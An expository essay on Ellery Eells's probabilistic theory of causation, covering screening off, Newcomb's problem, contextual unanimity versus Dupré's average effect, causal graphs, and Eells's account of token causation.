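# Ellery Eells's Probabilistic Causality and the foundations of causal decision theory

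## Why correlation is a poor guide to causes and to choices

Theories of probabilistic causality hold, roughly, that a cause makes its effect more probable but need not make it certain. Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, developed one such theory at length in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991). On his account, a cause raises the probability of its effect when the other relevant causes are held fixed. Eells came to the philosophy of causation from decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. Both fields face the difficulty that one thing can be excellent evidence for another without helping to cause it.

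### Causes that raise probabilities

In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as an event of a kind that is always followed by another kind of event. Smoking does not fit this definition as a cause of lung cancer, since many smokers never develop the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two possible reasons for these exceptions. Smokers differ, for instance in their genes, and a full description of each smoker might remove the exceptions. Or the world may be indeterministic, in which case no description would remove them. A probabilistic theory is compatible with either explanation. It is also better at excluding irrelevant conditions. Salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water, so the hex meets Hume's definition, but it does not make dissolving more likely, since unhexed salt dissolves just as reliably.

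To state the theory one needs conditional probability. The probability of E given C is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability that C occurs:

P(E | C) = P(E & C) / P(C)

In a table of counts, the probability of E given C is the share of C cases that are also E cases. Patrick Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, illustrates this with old cholera records covering 818 people. Of the 279 who were inoculated, 276 escaped the disease, so the probability of escaping given inoculation is 276/279, or 98.9 per cent. Of the other 539 people, 473 escaped, or 87.8 per cent.

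The first and simplest idea of a probabilistic cause is then that C causes E just in case

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C).

Inoculation passes this test. Some authors, including Suppes, instead compare P(E | C) with the unconditional probability P(E). The two comparisons always agree, because P(E) is a weighted average of P(E | C) and P(E | not-C) and so lies between them. In the cholera records, P(E) is 749/818, or 91.6 per cent.

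When the inequality holds, C and E are positively correlated, and correlation is symmetric. "C raises the probability of E" amounts to P(E & C) > P(E) × P(C), which still holds when C and E are swapped. Eells makes this point near the start of his second chapter, *Spurious correlation and probability increase* (1991). In the cholera records, 36.8 per cent of those who escaped the disease had been inoculated, against 4.3 per cent of those who fell ill. By the simple test, escaping cholera was therefore a cause of the earlier inoculation.

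One can block this result by stipulating that causes come before their effects, and Eells does so. But the stipulation is no help with the other fault, for which the standard example, due to Richard Jeffrey, is a barometer. A fall in atmospheric pressure makes the mercury drop, and shortly afterwards it brings a storm. The mercury drops first and a storm is then much more likely, yet nobody thinks the mercury causes the weather. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody keeps a record for 1,000 days:

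| | Mercury drops | Mercury does not drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure has fallen | 144 storms in 180 days (80%) | 16 storms in 20 days (80%) |
| Pressure has not fallen | 4 storms in 40 days (10%) | 76 storms in 760 days (10%) |
| All days | 148 storms in 220 days (67%) | 92 storms in 780 days (12%) |

Over all days, a drop in the mercury raises the probability of a storm from 12 to 67 per cent. A correlation like this, which does not come from either factor causing the other, is called spurious.

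### Screening off

The upper two rows of the table already contain the remedy. On days when the pressure has fallen, storms are equally common whether or not the mercury drops, and the same is true on the remaining days. The mercury matters in the bottom row only because a drop is a sign that the pressure has fallen. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), called this relation screening off. A factor B screens off C from E when C makes no further difference to the probability of E once B is given:

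P(E | C & B) = P(E | B)

Reichenbach used screening off to repair the simple test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, C is a cause of E if and only if C occurs before E, C raises the probability of E, and no event before or simultaneous with C screens C off from E, a condition that rules out the mercury as a cause.

The restriction to events no later than C is needed because an intermediate step, like a common cause, can screen off one event from another. Unprotected sex causes AIDS by way of HIV infection, and among people who already have the virus, how they caught it makes no difference to their risk of AIDS. The infection therefore screens off the sex from the disease, although the sex was a cause of the disease. Without the restriction, every cause that works entirely through an intermediate step would be wrongly excluded.

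Suppes reached an equivalent definition independently in 1970. He calls an event a prima facie cause of another if it comes earlier and raises the other's probability. A prima facie cause is spurious if the circumstances before it can be partitioned, meaning divided into mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every case, so that within each alternative it makes no difference to the other event's probability. A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious. Wesley Salmon, in a 1980 article also called *Probabilistic Causality*, applies these definitions to the barometer. The falling mercury is a prima facie cause of the storm, but a spurious one, because earlier atmospheric conditions screen it off.

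Salmon also points out a difference between Suppes and Reichenbach that is lost in the textbook definition. Suppes took the order of time for granted, but Reichenbach wanted to derive the direction of time from causal relations, so he could not use "earlier than" in his basic definitions. He relied instead on what he called a conjunctive fork, in which a third factor raises the probability of each of two correlated events, and both its presence and its absence screen the two events off from each other. Pressure, mercury and storm form such a fork in the table above.

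The conjunctive fork counts too many things as common causes. Salmon reports a counterexample by Ellis Crasnow. Brown usually takes the 8.30 bus to work. On certain mornings he takes the 7.30, and on exactly those mornings he finds the coffee already made and a visitor arriving to see him. The early bus ride, the coffee and the visit satisfy all the conditions for a conjunctive fork, but the bus ride causes neither the coffee nor the visit. All three result from an appointment that the secretary made the day before. The account is still right that the coffee does not cause the visit, but it misidentifies the common cause, because anything correlated closely enough with the real common cause will screen off the coffee from the visit just as well.

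Suppes saw the opposite threat, that every cause would turn out to be spurious. Given a finished set of data with no probabilities of zero or one, someone who looks at the outcomes can always construct an artificial event that screens off any prima facie cause. Suppes therefore defined genuine causes relative to a fixed set of concepts, from which the screening events must come. This rules out such artificial events, but it makes whether a cause is genuine depend on which concepts one has admitted.

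The repaired test still requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect overall, but a common cause can hide a real causal connection as easily as it can create the appearance of one. Later writers, including Eells, therefore compare probabilities within background contexts, each of which fixes the other causes of the effect as present or absent.

### Newcomb's problem

Relying on correlation can lead to bad choices as well as bad causal inferences. The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that convinced philosophers of this, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Eells opens *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) with it. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being in whose predictive powers you have enormous confidence has already put the million in the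 opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes rests on a principle of dominance. As Eells states it, you should do the first of two acts if you must do one or the other, your act does not causally affect which state of affairs obtains, and you are better off with the first act in either state. All three conditions hold here. The money is in place or it is not, and taking both boxes, the second row of the table, is better by $1,000 in each column.

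Dominance reasoning requires that your choice not affect which state you are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* imagines a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and so doesn't study. Her reasoning has the form of dominance, but it violates this condition because studying affects whether she passes. Newcomb's problem meets the condition, because the prediction was made yesterday and your choice now doesn't affect it.

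The case for taking one box starts from the fact that the predictor is very accurate, so your act is strong evidence of what it foresaw. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and you will almost certainly find the million. If you take both, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that too, and you will almost certainly leave with $1,000. Taking one box therefore looks better, because it makes a million dollars highly probable rather than a thousand.

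These two lines of thought correspond to evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities to evaluate an act by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that one performs it. Anything the act is a sign of counts towards its value, including past events. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Studying is a sign of passing because it helps the student pass, so the two theories give the same result in that case. They give different results when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to produce.

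Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the barometer case, since some earlier state of the agent leads to both the choice and the prediction, much as the pressure leads to both the mercury's drop and the storm. To a causal decision theorist, leaving the $1,000 behind in order to get the million is like propping up the mercury to prevent the rain. The medical versions of the problem have this structure without a fantastic predictor. In them, a single underlying condition produces both an illness and an attractive but harmless habit, so giving up the habit would be a sign of better health but would not improve it.

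One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists agree, but deny that this settles the question. They say that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, and that each one-boxer who finds the million could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also allow that it would be rational, before the prediction, to become the kind of person who takes one box, because one's character can still influence what the predictor does. The two sides therefore disagree about whether good fortune that was fixed before an act should count in the act's favour. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

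### How Eells came to write on causality

Some evidential decision theorists favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a choice one might expect only from causal decision theorists. In his *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for the reissue of Eells's 1982 book, Brian Skyrms recalls that Jeffrey, the architect of evidential decision theory, thought causal decision theory gave the right answer. In 1982 Eells also held that one should take both boxes, but he thought that the evidential rule, not causal decision theory, was correct.

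He could hold both because he denied that the evidential rule, properly applied, recommends one box. His argument, now known as the tickle defence, depends on what agents know about their own beliefs and desires. If the argument works, the rule gives the same prescriptions as dominance and causal decision theory, without using causal notions to calculate expected utility. The defence relied on Reichenbach's idea of screening off, which Eells was using in decision theory well before he wrote a book on causation. Eells and Elliott Sober later acknowledged, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, that the 1982 argument assumed that a common cause forms a conjunctive fork with its joint effects, and they set out to defend the evidential theory without that assumption.

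Eells's 1982 book grew out of his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley. In the preface to *Probabilistic Causality*, he traces his interest in causality to the same source, and to Newcomb's problem in particular. He writes that causal decision theory was meant to accommodate the fact that the evidential significance of one factor for another need not match its causal significance, and that its ideas and techniques are "quite similar" to those of probabilistic causality. He does not develop the comparison. In the book's *Introduction* (1991), he lists rational decision as one application of the theory, alongside scientific explanation and probabilistic laws, but warns that "very little is said about such applications". Readers who want the connection in detail have to piece it together from the mathematics and Eells's other writings.

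The 1991 book is organized around two sorts of causal claim. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a type-level claim. It relates factors, meaning properties or types of event, and is not about any particular person. "Jill's smoking caused her cancer" is a token-level claim. It relates two particular events and can be true only if Jill smoked and developed cancer. The first five chapters deal with the type level, covering populations and probability, spurious correlation, causal interaction, causal intermediaries, and the order of causes and effects in time. The sixth, *Token-level probabilistic causation*, deals with particular events, and Eells thinks it probably contains the book's most novel proposals.

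Eells gives token causation a separate theory. Christopher Hitchcock (1993) remarks in *Generalized Causal Relevance* that not everyone who works on probabilistic causality thinks it needs one. But a type-level claim can certainly be true when the corresponding token-level claim is false. Sober's *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* gives the example of a smoker who has a heart attack. Smoking may have raised his risk, but something quite different may have caused the attack.

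## How to test whether one kind of factor causes another

Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) gives an example of a third factor hiding a real cause. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, but that smokers exercise much more than other people and that exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. Smokers may then have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though they have more of it both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Cartwright's solution was to require that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every background context, that is, however the other causes are held fixed. Brian Skyrms offered a slightly weaker condition in *Causal Necessity* (1980). Eells's test for type-level causes is similar to Cartwright's but more detailed.

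### The steps of the test

The first step is to name a population. In *Populations and probability* (1991), the opening chapter of his book, Eells argues that type-level causation is a relation among a cause, an effect, a particular population, and the kind of population one takes it to be. The kind matters because the frequencies in any actual group depend partly on chance. Hitchcock explains in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993) that Eells somewhat reluctantly identified probabilities with the frequencies that would emerge over an endless series of populations of the same kind.

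Next, one lists the other factors that promote or prevent the effect. For lung cancer, these might include asbestos exposure and a genetic predisposition. Eells (1986) argued in *Probabilistic Causal Interaction* that the theory needed more care with factors that change how the candidate cause influences the effect. These belong on the list even if they neither promote nor prevent the effect themselves.

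One removes from this list every factor that the candidate cause influences, because an intermediate step can screen off a cause from its effect, as HIV infection does. If smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, holding tar fixed would make smoking look irrelevant.

Holding an intermediate step fixed can also make a partly protective factor look purely harmful. In Germund Hesslow's well-known example, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk more. Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, cite a threefold increase for one generation of pills and a twelvefold increase for pregnancy. If one holds pregnancy fixed, the pill appears only harmful, although it protects many women who would otherwise have become pregnant. Eells also excludes factors that the effect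 influences, such as treatment for lung cancer, from those to be held fixed.

Cartwright admits that her similar rule excludes too much. Tar can also come from a polluted workplace, and one would like to hold that tar fixed, but the rule excludes all tar because smoking can produce it. She kept the rule because she had no better one.

The factors that remain define the background contexts. Each context, written K, is one complete setting of these factors as present or absent, so n factors yield 2ⁿ contexts. Within each context one compares P(E | C, K) with P(E | not-C, K). Eells recognises four results:

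| Verdict on C | Probability of E when C is present, compared with when it is absent |
|---|---|
| Positive cause | Higher in every context |
| Negative cause | Lower in every context |
| Causally neutral | The same in every context |
| Mixed cause | Any other pattern |

For every verdict except "neutral", C must also come before E. Cartwright thought this condition unnecessary, because the contexts for testing whether C causes E differ from those for testing whether E causes C. Eells and others argued that without the condition, her account would still sometimes count an effect as the cause of its own cause.

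Contextual unanimity requires a positive cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context. Skyrms required only that a cause raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. The two conditions give different answers for a poison with a perfect antidote, since the poison does not change the probability of death for people who have taken the antidote. The poison is a cause of death on Skyrms's condition, but a mixed cause on Eells's in any population where some people have taken the antidote. Cartwright would say that the cause of death is taking the poison without the antidote. She treats acid and alkali poisons this way, since either can kill alone but the two may be harmless together.

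Comparing C with not-C raises a further difficulty, because the absence of one factor can cover several alternatives. Hitchcock considers a drug trial in which patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. If the placebo and the strong dose are equally common, patients who do not get the moderate dose recover with probability 0.55. The moderate dose then counts as a negative cause of recovery, though it doubles a patient's chances compared with the placebo. It becomes a positive cause once there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses. Holding other factors fixed doesn't help, since the problem lies in the candidate cause itself. Hitchcock proposes reporting how the probability of recovery varies with the dose, instead of reducing the doses to a single contrast between C and not-C.

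### A reversal, and the causal knowledge needed to resolve it

Suppose that half the people in a region smoke, that 80 per cent of smokers live in the country, and that 80 per cent of non-smokers live in the city, where the air is bad. These are invented figures for 2,000 people:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 80 cancers in 800 people (10%) | 10 cancers in 200 people (5%) |
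| City | 60 cancers in 200 people (30%) | 200 cancers in 800 people (25%) |
| Everyone | 140 cancers in 1,000 people (14%) | 210 cancers in 1,000 people (21%) |

In this example, smokers have less cancer than nonsmokers overall, but more in both the country and the city. Their overall rate is lower only because most of them breathe country air. Suppose country life encourages smoking and smoking does not influence where people live. Residence then remains a factor to hold fixed, country and city are the two background contexts, and smoking is a positive cause of cancer.

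The same figures fit another story equally well, in which city landlords refuse to house smokers, so people who take up smoking move to the country. Smoking now influences residence, so residence is removed from the list. That leaves only the bottom row to compare, and smoking counts as a negative cause of cancer because it gets people out of the city.

Eells and Cartwright both accept that applying the test requires already knowing something about what causes what, so the test cannot define causation in terms of probability alone. As Cartwright observes, two worlds could agree in all their probabilities and differ in their causal laws. The test is still useful to someone who knows the other causes of an effect and wants to find out whether one more factor also causes it.

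We also need causal knowledge to keep irrelevant factors off the list. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men. When statisticians divided the applicants by department, most departments turned out to admit women at about the same rate as men, and some at a higher rate. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright remarks that nobody would have accepted this as a defence of Berkeley if the difference had disappeared when applicants were divided by how well they roller-skated. Roller-skating, unlike applying to a crowded department, is presumably not a cause of rejection.

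The Berkeley case is more complicated than she suggests. If being a woman influences which department a person applies to, then department is an intermediate step, and under her own rule it should not be held fixed. Holding it fixed would show whether departments treated men and women alike, which is a narrower question than whether being a woman made rejection more likely.

### The rare gene and the average effect

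We can add a rare gene, carried by a random 1 per cent of the population, to the story in which smoking has no influence on where people live. Among carriers in both the country and the city, the risk of cancer is 0.15 for non-smokers and 0.05 for smokers. Everyone else has the risks in the table. There are now four background contexts, and smoking lowers the probability of cancer in the two with the gene, so it is now a mixed cause on Eells's classification.

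John Dupré raised a case of this kind in *Probabilistic Causality Emancipated* (1984). The case is also a problem for Skyrms's condition, because smoking lowers the probability of lung cancer in some contexts. Few people who heard of such a gene would stop saying that smoking causes lung cancer. Dupré adds in *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells* (1990) that nobody has the evidence to rule out such a minority. So if causes must be unanimous, nobody has good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer in the population at large.

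Dupré proposed to judge a cause by what it does in a fair sample, meaning a sample in which the other causal factors are as common as in the whole population. C then causes E if and only if

Σ P(E | C, K) P(K) > Σ P(E | not-C, K) P(K),

where each sum runs over all the background contexts. With the gene included, the left side is 0.1985 and the right side 0.15. The difference, 0.0485, is the average effect of smoking. One can also get it directly: smoking adds 0.05 to the risk of 99 per cent of people and takes 0.10 from the risk of the other 1 per cent, and 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0485. Randomised trials estimate this quantity, because assigning people to groups by lot tends to give each group the same mix of background factors.

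Eells replied in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré* (1987) that causal claims are always relative to a population. Smoking is a positive cause of cancer among people without the gene, a negative cause among carriers, and a mixed cause in the combined population. These three claims are more informative than a single statement about the average.

Eells also objected that Dupré's verdicts depend on how common the background factors happen to be. In the present example, smoking would count as preventing cancer if more than a third of the population carried the gene, even though its effect on each carrier and non-carrier would be unchanged. Eells concluded that average effect is "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Dupré accepted the dependence and saw nothing wrong with it. Smoking might have protected people if human biochemistry had been different, and he could not see why a population's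 make-up should matter any less than its biochemistry.

Dupré's more serious complaint was that nobody could carry out Eells's division. Thirty-one relevant factors would yield over two billion contexts, a number of the same order as the human population, so many contexts would contain nobody. If only occupied contexts counted, the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer. Eells can avoid that absurdity because his probabilities concern an endless series of populations, not just the people who actually exist. But the practical problem remains, because a controlled experiment measures only an average. For somebody who requires unanimity, a successful trial shows that the treatment works in some population, but not which one.

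Twardy and Korb argue that unanimity is too lax. If a treatment improves survival by 300 per cent in one group of patients and by 5 per cent in another, it counts as a positive cause in both. The requirement thus ignores even enormous differences in strength, although it makes any reversal decisive. Twardy and Korb propose relating causal claims to contexts in which no further factor would change the probability at all, which makes Dupré's practical problem worse.

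Eells kept averages in his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* notes that he uses the difference between Dupré's two sums as a measure, the "Average Degree of Causal Significance", on page 88 of his 1991 book. He and Dupré could therefore agree on every number in the smoking example, including the 0.0485, and on which factors are causally relevant. The encyclopedia concludes that they disagreed about how to use the word "cause". That describes their disagreement about the gene, but Dupré also doubted that there is any complete list of relevant factors to divide a population by. If there isn't, Eells's theory may give no final verdict in some cases.

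### Which factors need holding fixed

To find an average effect, nobody needs a complete list. The reason is easiest to see with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly causes. The smoking example has four arrows:

smoking ← residence → cancer

smoking → cancer ← gene

Two paths connect smoking and cancer. One is the arrow from smoking to cancer. The other runs back from smoking to residence and then forward to cancer, and it produces a correlation that smoking does not cause. Statisticians call this confounding. Holding residence fixed blocks the second path. The gene lies on no path between smoking and cancer, so it cannot confound them, however much it changes smoking's effect on cancer.

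Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, and others who developed these graphs define causal effects by means of interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If experimenters chose by lot who was to smoke, the arrow from residence to smoking would disappear. P(E | do(C)) is the probability that E would have after an intervention that brought about C. One can often calculate it without intervening. If a set of factors Z blocks every non-causal path between C and E, and C influences none of the factors in Z, then

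P(E | do(C)) = Σ P(E | C, Z) P(Z),

where the sum runs over the possible settings of Z. When Z contains every factor on Eells's list, the right-hand side is the same as Dupré's sum for C. Cartwright had already used a sum of this form in 1979 to decide whether a strategy is effective. The graph adds a way of telling when a shorter list will do. In the smoking example, with the gene present, different choices of Z have these results:

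| Factors held fixed | Risk for smokers | Risk for non-smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1391 | 0.2094 | −0.0703 |
| Gene only | 0.1391 | 0.2094 | −0.0703 |
| Residence only | 0.1985 | 0.1500 | +0.0485 |
| Residence and gene | 0.1985 | 0.1500 | +0.0485 |

Investigators can find the right average by holding residence fixed, even if they have never heard of the gene. If they ignore residence, they will conclude that smoking prevents cancer, no matter how much they know about the gene.

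Weinberger (2025), in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, makes the same point with exercise and heart disease. Suppose exercise lowers the risk by 0.2 for the quarter of people with a family history of the disease and by 0.1 for everyone else. If nothing confounds exercise and heart disease, a random sample will show the average reduction of 0.125 even if nobody has asked about family histories.

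Holding extra factors fixed can even produce misleading correlations. In another of Weinberger's examples, good food and a good view each make a restaurant popular. Among popular restaurants, those with a good view will tend to have worse food, since either attraction is enough to bring in customers. A study of whether a view affects the food should therefore not hold popularity fixed. Eells's rule gives the same result here, because the view influences popularity.

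A graph can also represent a causal connection that does not show up in the overall probabilities. If the pill's two influences on thrombosis cancelled exactly, Eells's test would classify the pill as neutral. Twardy and Korb object that the pill would still affect thrombosis by two routes, both of which would appear in the graph.

### Did Eells run two problems together?

Weinberger argues that Eells and other probabilistic theorists confused confounding with variation between contexts. The evidence is a passage in Eells's reply to Dupré, where Eells says that raising the probability "on average" is not enough, because the correlation may be spurious. Requiring an increase in every background context, Eells says, controls for the correlated factors that produce spurious correlation.

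The smoking table shows why this fails as an argument for unanimity. Comparing smokers with non-smokers separately in the country and in the city removes the confounding, and averaging the two differences does not bring it back. Neither step requires the differences to point the same way. If "on average" means the raw comparison of 14 with 21 per cent, Eells was right to reject it, but Dupré would also have been right to reject it, since his sum weights smokers and non-smokers by the same mix of contexts.

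The charge is much weaker against the 1991 book, in which Eells gives the two problems separate chapters. In the fourth chapter, *Causal intermediaries and transitivity* (1991), he recalls defining a spurious correlation as one whose degree differs from the degree of causal significance because of separate causes of the effect. By that definition, the raw difference of −0.07 in the smoking example is spurious, since the true average effect is about +0.05. The definition is close to Weinberger's own account of confounding as whatever biases the measurement of an effect, and it does not require the effect to have the same direction in every context. Eells then treats interaction, the source of mixed causes, as a separate problem.

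Eells also had a reason to hold the gene fixed that is unrelated to confounding, namely that the gene reverses smoking's effect. If one divides the population by residence alone, smoking raises the average risk from 0.051 to 0.0995 in the country and from 0.249 to 0.2975 in the city. It therefore looks like a positive cause, even though it protects carriers of the gene. To learn whether smoking ever lowers the risk, one has to look for factors that might reverse its effect, and these can't be identified from a graph that shows only which variables cause which.

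Weinberger's criticism still holds in one respect, because Eells had no general rule for deciding when a shorter list of factors is enough to remove confounding. Weinberger argues that without such a rule, the only way to guard against a further reversal is to divide the population by every cause of the effect, and Dupré had already explained why nobody could do that.

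## How to judge whether one event caused another

The type-level test can't establish whether one particular event caused another, even with a complete list of relevant factors. *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (Hitchcock 1995) illustrates this with a story by I. J. Good. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff at Sherlock Holmes, with a 90 per cent chance of killing him. Watson gets to the boulder first. He can't see Holmes, so he pushes it off in a random direction, which cuts the chance of death to 10 per cent. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Most people would say that Watson's push caused the death, even though pushes like his tend to prevent deaths.

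In an example of Cartwright's, a gardener sprays some poison oak with a defoliant that cuts its chance of surviving the month from 90 to 10 per cent. The plant survives, but nobody would say the spraying caused this. The probabilities are the same as in Good's story, so comparing the chance of the outcome with and without the earlier event doesn't distinguish the two cases. Eells proposed looking at how the probability changes after the earlier event.

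### Following the probability through time

Eells set out this theory in the sixth chapter of his 1991 book. He restated it in *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the identity of events* (2002), which reappeared in Eells and Fetzer's *The Place of Probability in Science* (2010). He takes an event to be the presence of a property at a particular time and place. To ask about token causation, one must therefore specify which property of the earlier event and which of the later one are in question.

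One then fixes the background context. For a single case, only the context that actually obtained matters, whereas at the type level every context does. One chooses the factors that make up this context by much the same rules as before, again leaving out any that the earlier event influenced. Some of the factors included may arise after that event.

Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* gives an example where this last point matters. Two gunmen fire at a Ming vase, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting it. One hits and the other misses. Given the other shot, each raised the probability that the vase would shatter from 0.5 to 0.75, but only one shattered it. Eells answers that these figures leave out part of the context. For the shot that missed, one should hold fixed that the other bullet was about to strike the vase, so the shot that missed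 made no difference. For the shot that hit, one should hold fixed that the other bullet was off course, so the shot that hit raised the probability from 0 to 0.5.

With the context fixed, one follows the probability of the later event E through time:

P(E | Kₐ & Kₜ)

Here Kₐ is the actual background context, and Kₜ is everything else relevant to E that has fallen into place by time t. One starts just before the earlier event C and continues until E happens, when the probability becomes 1. Eells distinguishes four patterns:

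| Verdict | Probability of E |
|---|---|
| E happened because of C | Higher just after C than just before, and stays higher until E |
| E happened despite C | Lower just after C than just before |
| E happened independently of C | The same just after C as just before |
| E happened autonomously of C | Higher just after C than just before, but returns to its earlier level or below before E |

The size of the change in E's probability from just before C to just after it roughly measures how strongly E happened because of C or despite it. The probability at the exact moment of C is not used.

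"Autonomously" is the least intuitive of the four verdicts. It would apply if a golfer's good shot made a hole-in-one more likely, a bad bounce then made it very unlikely, and a lucky ricochet finally sent the ball in.

Like the type-level test, these patterns do not define causation. Eells restricted the theory to indeterministic cases. If the relevant facts at each moment already guaranteed the outcome, its probability would be 1 throughout and the patterns could not appear.

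### The sliced golf ball

Deborah Rosen devised the most famous example of a cause that seems to make its effect less likely. A golfer slices her shot well to the right, but the ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* explains how Eells's theory can count the slice as a cause. Before the club strikes, the golfer has a reasonable chance of hitting the ball squarely. At the moment of the slice, the ball is unlikely to go in. Once it leaves the club heading for the tree, it is more likely to go in than it was before the stroke.

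The middle column below gives invented figures that follow this account. In the right-hand column, the ball leaves the club on a course that would just miss the tree but curls into it by chance.

| Moment | Heading for the tree | Heading just past the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the club strikes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| As the club strikes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Just after the ball leaves the club | 0.30 | 0.01 |
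| Just after the ball hits the tree | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The ball drops into the hole | 1 | 1 |

The ball goes in because of the slice under the figures in the middle column, but despite the slice under those in the right column.

Hitchcock, who wrote the encyclopedia's account, doubts that the probabilities the theory needs are the most natural ones for Rosen's story, and that changing them would change our causal judgement in the way Eells requires. The right-hand column supports his doubts. A spectator who saw the ball fly off to the right would probably have given it almost no chance of going in until it bounced. It would still be natural to say that the slice sent the ball into the hole by way of the tree, and few people would take this back on learning that the ball had curled slightly in the air.

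The bounce is easier to classify. Glynn (2011) points out in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* that the ball is already going wide just before it reaches the tree, so hitting the tree raises the ball's chance of going in. Eells's theory gives the same result in both columns.

### When a backup cause stands ready

One cause pre-empts another when it produces an effect that the other would otherwise have produced. In an old example, a man crossing the desert has two enemies. One poisons his reserve can of water, and the other, who doesn't know about the poison, makes a hole in the can. The water leaks away before he needs it, and he dies of thirst.

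Eells's theory correctly implies that the poisoner did not cause the death. The hole and the resulting dehydration did not depend on the poison, so one holds them fixed, and the poison then makes no difference to the man's chance of dying. The hole is a harder case because, if thirst was less certain to kill him than the poison, the hole lowered his chance of dying when the poisoning is held fixed. Eells accepts that in this version the man died despite the hole, but adds that he died *of thirst* because of it.

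Douglas Ehring's *Preemption and Eells on Token Causation* (1994) illustrates the difficulty with a patient who will almost certainly die without drug A or drug B. Either drug gives him a 50 per cent chance of survival, and nothing can raise it further. Someone releases drug B, which guarantees that he will receive at least one of the drugs. Then, improbably, someone releases drug A. Drug A reaches the delivery mechanism first and blocks drug B, and the patient survives. Drug A seems to have saved him. But his chance of survival was already 50 per cent when the release of A began and stayed there, so on Eells's theory he survived independently of that release.

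Eells replies that the release of drug A caused the patient to survive *with drug A in his veins* and caused the mechanism to block drug B, but did not cause the survival itself. His reply assumes that whenever one cause pre-empts another, some feature of the outcome traces back to the actual cause and would have been missing if the backup had produced the outcome. Eells calls this the trace assumption.

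Eells concedes that the assumption could fail. Suppose a golf ball is rolling towards the hole with a 95 per cent chance of going in, and a squirrel kicks it onto another path. The new path gives it the same chance, and would bring it over the same point on the rim at the same time, speed and angle. The ball goes in. Eells thinks the kick did not, strictly speaking, cause the ball to go in, though it belongs in an explanation of how the ball got there. This view requires a distinction between causing and explaining, which he left for later work.

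Describing outcomes so finely creates a problem even where the trace assumption holds. David Lewis imagined an eight-man firing squad in which one gentle soldier does not shoot. He objected that if the prisoner's death counts as a different event when seven bullets hit him instead of eight, then the gentle soldier caused it by holding his fire. Eells answers that the soldier caused the prisoner to die *with exactly seven bullets in his heart*, but did not cause him to die. This is plausible, but Eells treats drug A the same way: its release caused survival with A, but did not cause survival. Most people would say that drug A saved the patient and that the gentle soldier did not kill the prisoner, and Eells does not explain this difference.

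### Are the two levels independent?

Eells held that one can infer very little, if anything, about token causes from type-level claims, or about type-level causes from token claims. Hitchcock agrees that type-level claims do not simply generalise over particular cases. For example, eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, although nobody has ever died that way. But he denies that examples like Watson's push show that the two levels are independent.

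To apply Eells's theory to the boulder, Hitchcock adds some details. The boulder can fall to the left, where it has a 98 per cent chance of killing Holmes, or to the right, where the chance is 2 per cent. Watson and Moriarty are equally likely to reach it first, so Holmes's chance of dying starts at 50 per cent. When Watson pushes, trying to send the boulder to the right, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If the boulder then teeters to the left, the chance jumps to 98 per cent, and Holmes dies because of the push. If it falls to the right and kills him anyway, he dies despite the push.

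Hitchcock objects that we judged Watson's push to be a cause before we heard which way the boulder fell. That judgement was part of the reason for wanting a separate theory of token causation, but in one version of the story Eells's theory implies that the push was not a cause.

His own solution is to make every causal claim relative to an alternative. Watson's push raised Holmes's chance of dying compared with nobody pushing the boulder, but lowered it compared with Moriarty pushing it. One can therefore say both that the push caused Holmes's death and that he died despite it. Likewise, as a kind of event, pushes like Watson's cause deaths compared with no push but prevent them compared with pushes like Moriarty's. The apparent conflict comes from changing the comparison, not from moving between single events and kinds of event.

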